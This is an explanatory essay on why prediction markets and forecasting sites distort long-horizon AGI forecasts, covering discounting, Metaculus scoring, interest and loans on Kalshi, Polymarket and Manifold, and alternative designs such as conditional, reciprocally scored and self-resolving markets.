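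Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the fall lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier. This fits poorly with the original argument, because under the standard theory investors who learned that AI was progressing faster would have pushed yields up.

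Taken literally, the theory would mean that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or post-scarcity by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI may shift income to wealthy people, who save more of it, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

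Theory also doesn't settle whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates, and Maresca has published models with both results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on stocks rises from 6% to over 20%.

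These models imply very different bands for a prediction market. A one-year band is 2.9 cents wide at 3% and 13.8 cents wide at 16%. If the later model is right, the band would almost vanish for a trader who compares the bet with a savings account and become very wide for one who compares it with stocks. The feedback is negligible so far, since a fall of 0.1 points in a 4% rate narrows even a nine-year band by about half a cent.

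### Why Metaculus has a different problem

Forecasters on Metaculus stake no money, so there is no band. They earn points instead, and the site's rules determine whether honest forecasts earn the most. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, every score is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. One version, the Baseline score, compares a forecast on a yes-or-no question with a coin toss. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the answer is YES and loses 132 if it is NO. Another, the Peer score, compares the forecast with everyone else's.

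A forecaster who believes *q* and enters *p* has an expected score that rises and falls with

q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best by entering their true belief. But the proof assumes that a point is worth the same after YES as after NO. If a point is instead worth *a* times as much after YES, the best entry becomes qa/(qa + 1 − q), the same formula as for the bettor whose money changes value.

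Impatience is one reason *a* might differ from 1, since forecasters receive their points sooner if the question resolves YES early. A forecaster who discounts points at 4% a year, believes there is a 50% chance of AGI within nine years and expects it in year three if it does arrive would do best to enter 56%. Few people think about points this way, but the formula also covers cases that Metaculus users have noticed. According to a note on the question of whether Metaculus would exist in 2030, quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, entering 99% was the best way to earn points regardless of the true chance, because the site couldn't deduct any if it no longer existed.

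Extinction is the reverse case. A commenter quoted in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended giving the lowest possible probability for human extinction by 2100, since no forecaster would be alive to be penalized for being wrong. The commenter called this advice "pseudo humorous", but the person quoting it thought some forecasters took it seriously and warned readers not to defer to Metaculus on such questions. Another user replied that forecasters who game socially valuable questions should feel bad about it.

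The Metaculus question in dispute, *Human extinction by 2100* (2017), stood at 1% in October 2025. That could be an honest estimate. Someone who believes 1% would gain little more than one Baseline point by entering the minimum of 0.1%, and would have to wait until 2100 for it. Someone who believes 10% would gain about 15 points by doing the same. Forecasters also don't always enter the probability that would maximize their score. In November 2024, Metaculus showed a 95% chance that the site would exist in 2030, below the 99% that the note had called optimal.

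A distant resolution date probably does more harm by discouraging effort. The same page gave 2049 as the latest resolution date for any Metaculus question, yet the "general AI" question runs until 2199. One reader of Astral Codex Ten gave up on Metaculus because the reward was "stupid internet points a decade from now". Another reader, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, said it was easy to beat the crowd on older questions because most people hadn't updated their forecasts.

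Metaculus's current rules deal with some of this. It averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, counting zero for any time before the first forecast, so people who expect to do well have a reason to start early and keep their forecasts current. If a question resolves early, the time left until its scheduled close also counts as zero. Without that rule, forecasters on a question about whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030 could gain by entering nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve YES, and switching to a low number near the end.

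The drawback of this fairness is that a correct forecast of early AGI earns very few points. If the "general AI" question closes in 2199 and AGI arrives in 2033, forecasters get 13 years of scores averaged with 166 years of zeros. The highest possible Baseline score on a date question would shrink from 183 to about 13. Leaving a forecast untouched for a year affects less than 1% of the final average. Forecasters therefore have little incentive to put work into their forecasts, although they still have no reason to misstate their beliefs.

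Metaculus's record on AI questions is too small to show whether its forecasts are well calibrated. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* examined 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In simulations, forecasts with perfectly accurate probabilities did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score doesn't show that Metaculus was miscalibrated. The sample could also include only questions that had already resolved.

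Andrews and Farboodi's bond data offer some indirect evidence that people update forecasts that may not earn them anything for decades, perhaps because journalists and researchers quote those forecasts now. Enough forecasters revise their answers to the distant "general AI" question that the median moves around model releases, and the direction of those moves helped identify the releases after which yields fell most.

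## Which remedies work, and what does each leave unsolved?

An exchange can compensate traders for the wait by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, at 4.05% a year, according to its announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. By December 2026 the rate was 3.5%. Kalshi pays interest on both cash and open positions to US customers whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. The terms don't exclude any prediction market, so the AGI contracts seem to qualify.

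Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a 4% "holding reward", which it still offered in December 2026, but only in markets it selects. In March 2026 the 13 eligible events were all about politics or war, such as the 2028 US presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine. Unless Polymarket has since added AI to the list, traders earn no reward for holding its contract on OpenAI announcing AGI.

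Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so someone betting on AGI before 2035 can't count on today's rates. They also pay interest on the current value of a bet rather than on the original stake. In an example from Maresca, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. The trader then earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

### How much does interest help?

Suppose an exchange pays interest at a rate *i*, a trader could earn *r* elsewhere, and the trader puts the interest back into the same shares. The discount factor becomes

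D = ((1 + i) / (1 + r))^T

If the two rates are equal, *D* is 1 and the no-trade band disappears. But many traders compare a bet with stocks or other bets rather than a savings account.

| Return available elsewhere | 3-year band, no interest | 3-year band, 4% interest | 9-year band, no interest | 9-year band, 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 cents | 0 | 29.7 cents | 0 |
| 10% | 24.9 cents | 15.5 cents | 57.6 cents | 39.6 cents |
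| 20% | 42.1 cents | 34.9 cents | 80.6 cents | 72.4 cents |

Interest therefore helps least with the traders who have the best alternatives, and these probably include the most skilled bettors.

When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market lasting more than about 18 months had opened and resolved under either scheme. Gebele and Matthes's comparison of Kalshi with Polymarket suggests that interest makes the discount grow more slowly as the time to resolution increases, but the best direct test so far is a simulation.

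Maresca ran 400 markets, each with ten AI traders built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000. The event in each market had a true chance of either 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know which, but each saw the results of 200 random draws at the true probability. After ten rounds of trading, they divided their remaining cash between a safe asset paying 4% a year and a stock fund returning 10% on average. Half the markets resolved after four days and half after two years, and half of each group paid traders 4% interest on their bets.

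| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between the best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Before rounding, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, compared with the six or so that Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted. Interest removed 0.60 of the 0.72, or 83%. The effect on participation was much larger, and Maresca thinks it may matter more, because a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate.

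The 83% figure is imprecise. Given the reported significance level, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 points. When Maresca averaged prices over all ten rounds, the wait added only 0.32 points, and the benefit of interest was too small to distinguish from chance.

Maresca also removed traders with a low tolerance for risk from the experiment, because in pilot runs they put nearly all their money into the outside investments. The experiment therefore can't show whether interest would bring back traders who stay away, who are a large part of the long-horizon problem.

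Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the bias, partly because the simulated traders, unlike those on Intrade, had equally good information at both horizons. But the small error doesn't show that the band is harmless. At a 4% discount rate, a trader who believes 5% has no reason to trade a two-year contract priced between 4.6 and 12.2 cents, and a price about a point too high is well inside that band. Ten traders with similar information had little reason to push the price further up, but traders who disagree about AGI as widely as people do might.

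### Manifold's loans

In the version of Manifold's loan system that critics analysed in January 2026, users could borrow back 1% of the mana remaining in a bet each day, interest-free, and repay the total when the market resolved. A user who did this every day recovered half the stake after 69 days and 97% after a year. Commenters on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalled earlier figures of 4% and 1.5%. One warned against reading these percentages as interest rates, since they measure only how fast users get their mana back.

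The Manifold user brod argued in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* that loans barely help. In brod's example, a user bets 100 mana at even odds on a fair coin flip that resolves in a week, and values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The wait makes this bet worth −6.8 mana without loans, −6.6 with loans, and −0.07 with interest of 1% a day.

The example understates how much loans help. A week is too short for much of the stake to come back, and a discount rate of 1% a day is so steep that a mana due in a year is worth less than 0.03 mana today. For a user who discounts at 20% a year, waiting three years for a bet to resolve reduces the stake's present value by 42% if there is no loan. With a 1% daily loan and no caps, the reduction is about 5%, because the user gets most of the mana back within months and repays it only at the end. With interest of 5% a year instead of a loan, it would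 be 33%.

brod is right that a gradual loan can never remove the cost entirely, while interest can if it matches the user's discount rate. But users differ, and a rate high enough for the best bettors would create a lot of new mana. brod proposed paying 30% a year to accounts worth less than 10,000 mana and 3% to those worth more than a million.

How much loans help depends on their caps. As of April 2026, Manifold offered free daily loans of 1% to 3% of a position's value, up to the amount invested. A user without a subscription could owe no more than their equity, meaning the value of their bets minus what they had already borrowed. Loans on any one market couldn't exceed 5% of equity, and the market had to be public, ranked and at least a day old, with more than ten traders. Subscribers could also take "margin loans" on demand at 0.03% a day, which compounds to 11.6% a year.

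Under the overall cap, traders can still miss other bets while they wait for a market to resolve. Mana borrowed against a bet on AGI before 2035 can count toward the cap until 2035, which leaves less to borrow against other bets. One active trader, commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), had reached the cap with about 126,000 mana of loans and had no mana to invest in a three-year market where they saw a return of more than 5%.

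### The January 2026 debate

*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) replied to brod that interest and loans solve different problems. Interest makes up for the return on a safe investment outside the site. Good bettors also give up profits on other bets, and only getting their mana back lets them make those bets. Another user made a similar point about Manifold's own interest scheme: a series of short bets earns the same interest as one long bet, so interest gives nobody a reason to prefer the long one.

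On 10 January, Manifold announced both margin loans and interest of 5% a year, then withdrew the interest. It said that users had created fake markets to collect the interest, and that they found it less exciting than other promotions that would create as much new mana. A few days earlier, in a comment on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments*, one user had described opening a market called "resolves YES", putting nearly everything into it and using it as a piggy bank.

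In the same comments, a user called Ziddletwix disputed the premise, writing that most people don't notice small differences in expected profit and avoid long-term questions because they get no feedback or reward for years, and perhaps never if Manifold closes first. Neither side had data. When a user asked for evidence that Manifold's long-term markets were inaccurate, SG, who was announcing the changes for the site, replied that "things can always be better!"

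Ziddletwix's explanation is plausible for Manifold, where nobody can cash out. It is less convincing for Polymarket, where the rates that Gebele and Matthes measured look like the returns investors demand. If the explanation is right about Manifold, neither interest nor loans will improve AGI forecasts there much.

### Stakes that keep earning

A platform can hold the stakes in something that earns a return instead of paying interest itself. Warren Buffett used this approach when he bet the investment firm Protégé Partners that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. According to his 2017 letter to shareholders, each side spent about $318,000 on Treasury bonds that would pay $500,000 when the bet ended. They later moved the money into shares of Buffett's company, and the winner's charity received $2.2 million instead of the planned $1 million.

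Each winning share in a market could pay a dollar's worth of Treasury bills plus the interest they have earned. A trader who would otherwise hold Treasury bills then loses nothing by waiting. But the payout is still in dollars, so the price depends on what a dollar will be worth after AGI.

An index fund changes that calculation. Let *a* again be the value of a dollar in a world with AGI relative to one without, and let *s* be the corresponding ratio for the price of the fund. If each share pays one unit of the fund, the break-even price is

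p = qas / (qas + 1 − q)

A trader with a 30% belief and *a* at 0.5 would pay 18 cents for a share that pays in dollars. If it instead paid in index fund shares, and the fund would be worth twice as much with AGI as without it, the two effects would cancel and the trader would pay 30 cents. If the fund would be worth four times as much, the trader would pay 46 cents. Using the index fund means people who would otherwise own stocks don't lose returns while they wait, but the market price then depends on both the chance of AGI and its expected effect on share prices. Neither dollars nor fund shares solve the problem of extinction, since both would be worthless afterward.

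### Paying the believer first

Private bettors often avoid tying up their money by trusting each other. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* points out that if two friends bet $1,000, both can leave the money invested until one of them loses.

That doesn't help a believer in AGI doom, because they have to be paid before the event, as Colbourn was. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

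Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, like Colbourn's bet, is close to a loan. Yudkowsky repays double after 13 years if people survive, which is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. An ordinary loan would also go unpaid if everyone died, so however likely Yudkowsky thinks extinction is, the bet is better for him than borrowing only if a lender would charge him more than that. Caplan, like a buyer of NO shares on extinction, needs to compare returns only in the worlds where people survive.

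The design is more informative if people survive AGI and money keeps some value. A borrower would then still have to repay an ordinary loan after AGI, but the believer wouldn't have to repay the sceptic, and the more likely the believer thinks AGI is, the more that difference is worth. The believer also gets to spend the money before AGI changes its value. However, the sceptic takes on credit risk, because the believer may not repay years later, and an exchange can't hold the money as collateral if the believer has spent it.

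### Scoring forecasts before AGI arrives

Another approach is to bet on nearer events and link them to AGI. One market could ask whether an AI will pass some demanding test by the end of 2027. Two conditional markets could then ask whether AGI will arrive before 2033, one if the AI passes and one if it fails. A conditional market refunds its traders if its condition isn't met. If the chance of passing is 40%, and the chance of AGI is 60% after a pass and 10% after a failure, the overall chance is

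0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

Unlike the conditional markets, the test market pays out early and gives forecasters feedback. Even ignoring the money tied up in bets that end in a refund, a six-year wait at 4% puts a 21-cent band around each conditional price. Combining these prices with the 40% gives a range of 24 to 45 cents, the same as for a single six-year market with a 30% belief. The method reduces the distortion only if the link between the test and AGI comes from a source other than the conditional markets, such as research or expert judgement.

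A market can also pay out according to a later price. A one-year contract might pay whatever a share of "AGI before 2036" costs at the end of the year. Traders then wait one year instead of nine, but they are forecasting a price, so if they expect the long market to stay distorted, their forecasts will include the distortion. A trader who believes the chance of AGI before 2036 is 5% but expects the share to cost 28 cents next year should bet on 28 cents.

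Basing a payout on a market's price also gives traders a reason to move that price, as Polymarket's side market on the price of its Jesus market did in February 2026. Someone with 10,000 YES shares in such a side market collects $10,000 if the price crosses 5%, and can afford to lose thousands of dollars pushing it there. Long-dated AGI markets with few traders would be cheap to manipulate. Using the average price over a randomly chosen period would make manipulation more expensive.

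Interest paid on a bet's market value has the same weakness. brod imagined a trader pushing a share's price from 1% to 99% just before a fixed payment time and selling just afterwards. Polymarket avoids a fixed time by sampling positions at a random moment each hour. Kalshi uses the last traded prices at midnight, but a day's interest at 3.5% is about a cent on $100, so traders have little to gain.

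In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues (2021) score forecasters without using the outcome. They divide forecasters into groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast, so the organiser can pay as soon as that group has answered. If the other group's members are skilled and trying to be accurate, the easiest way to predict their median should be to work out the truth. On questions that could later be checked, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people scored on the outcome.

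Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching a target group's median, has two weaknesses when applied to AGI. Forecasters who can't talk to each other can still all enter the Metaculus median. The choice of target group can also determine the answer. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk that used reciprocal scoring, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among experienced general forecasters. Someone paid to match the general forecasters should enter a figure near 0.38%, even if they agree with the specialists.

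Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. Forecasters report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report there is some chance that the market ends. The last report then stands in for the truth, and the market pays earlier forecasters according to how far they moved the estimate toward it. A forecaster who changes the estimate from *p* to *p′*, when the final report is *f*, earns an amount proportional to

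f ln(p′/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

A forecaster who moves the estimate from 30% to 40% earns 0.045 if the final report is 45% and loses 0.044 if it is 25%. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, since nobody comes after them to judge their reports.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the last forecaster knows more than the earlier ones, having seen all their reports and having some private information as well. It also assumes that forecasters understand how other people's information bears on the question. On AGI, people with much the same facts disagree about what they imply, so a forecaster may earn more by guessing the next person's theory than by improving the estimate.
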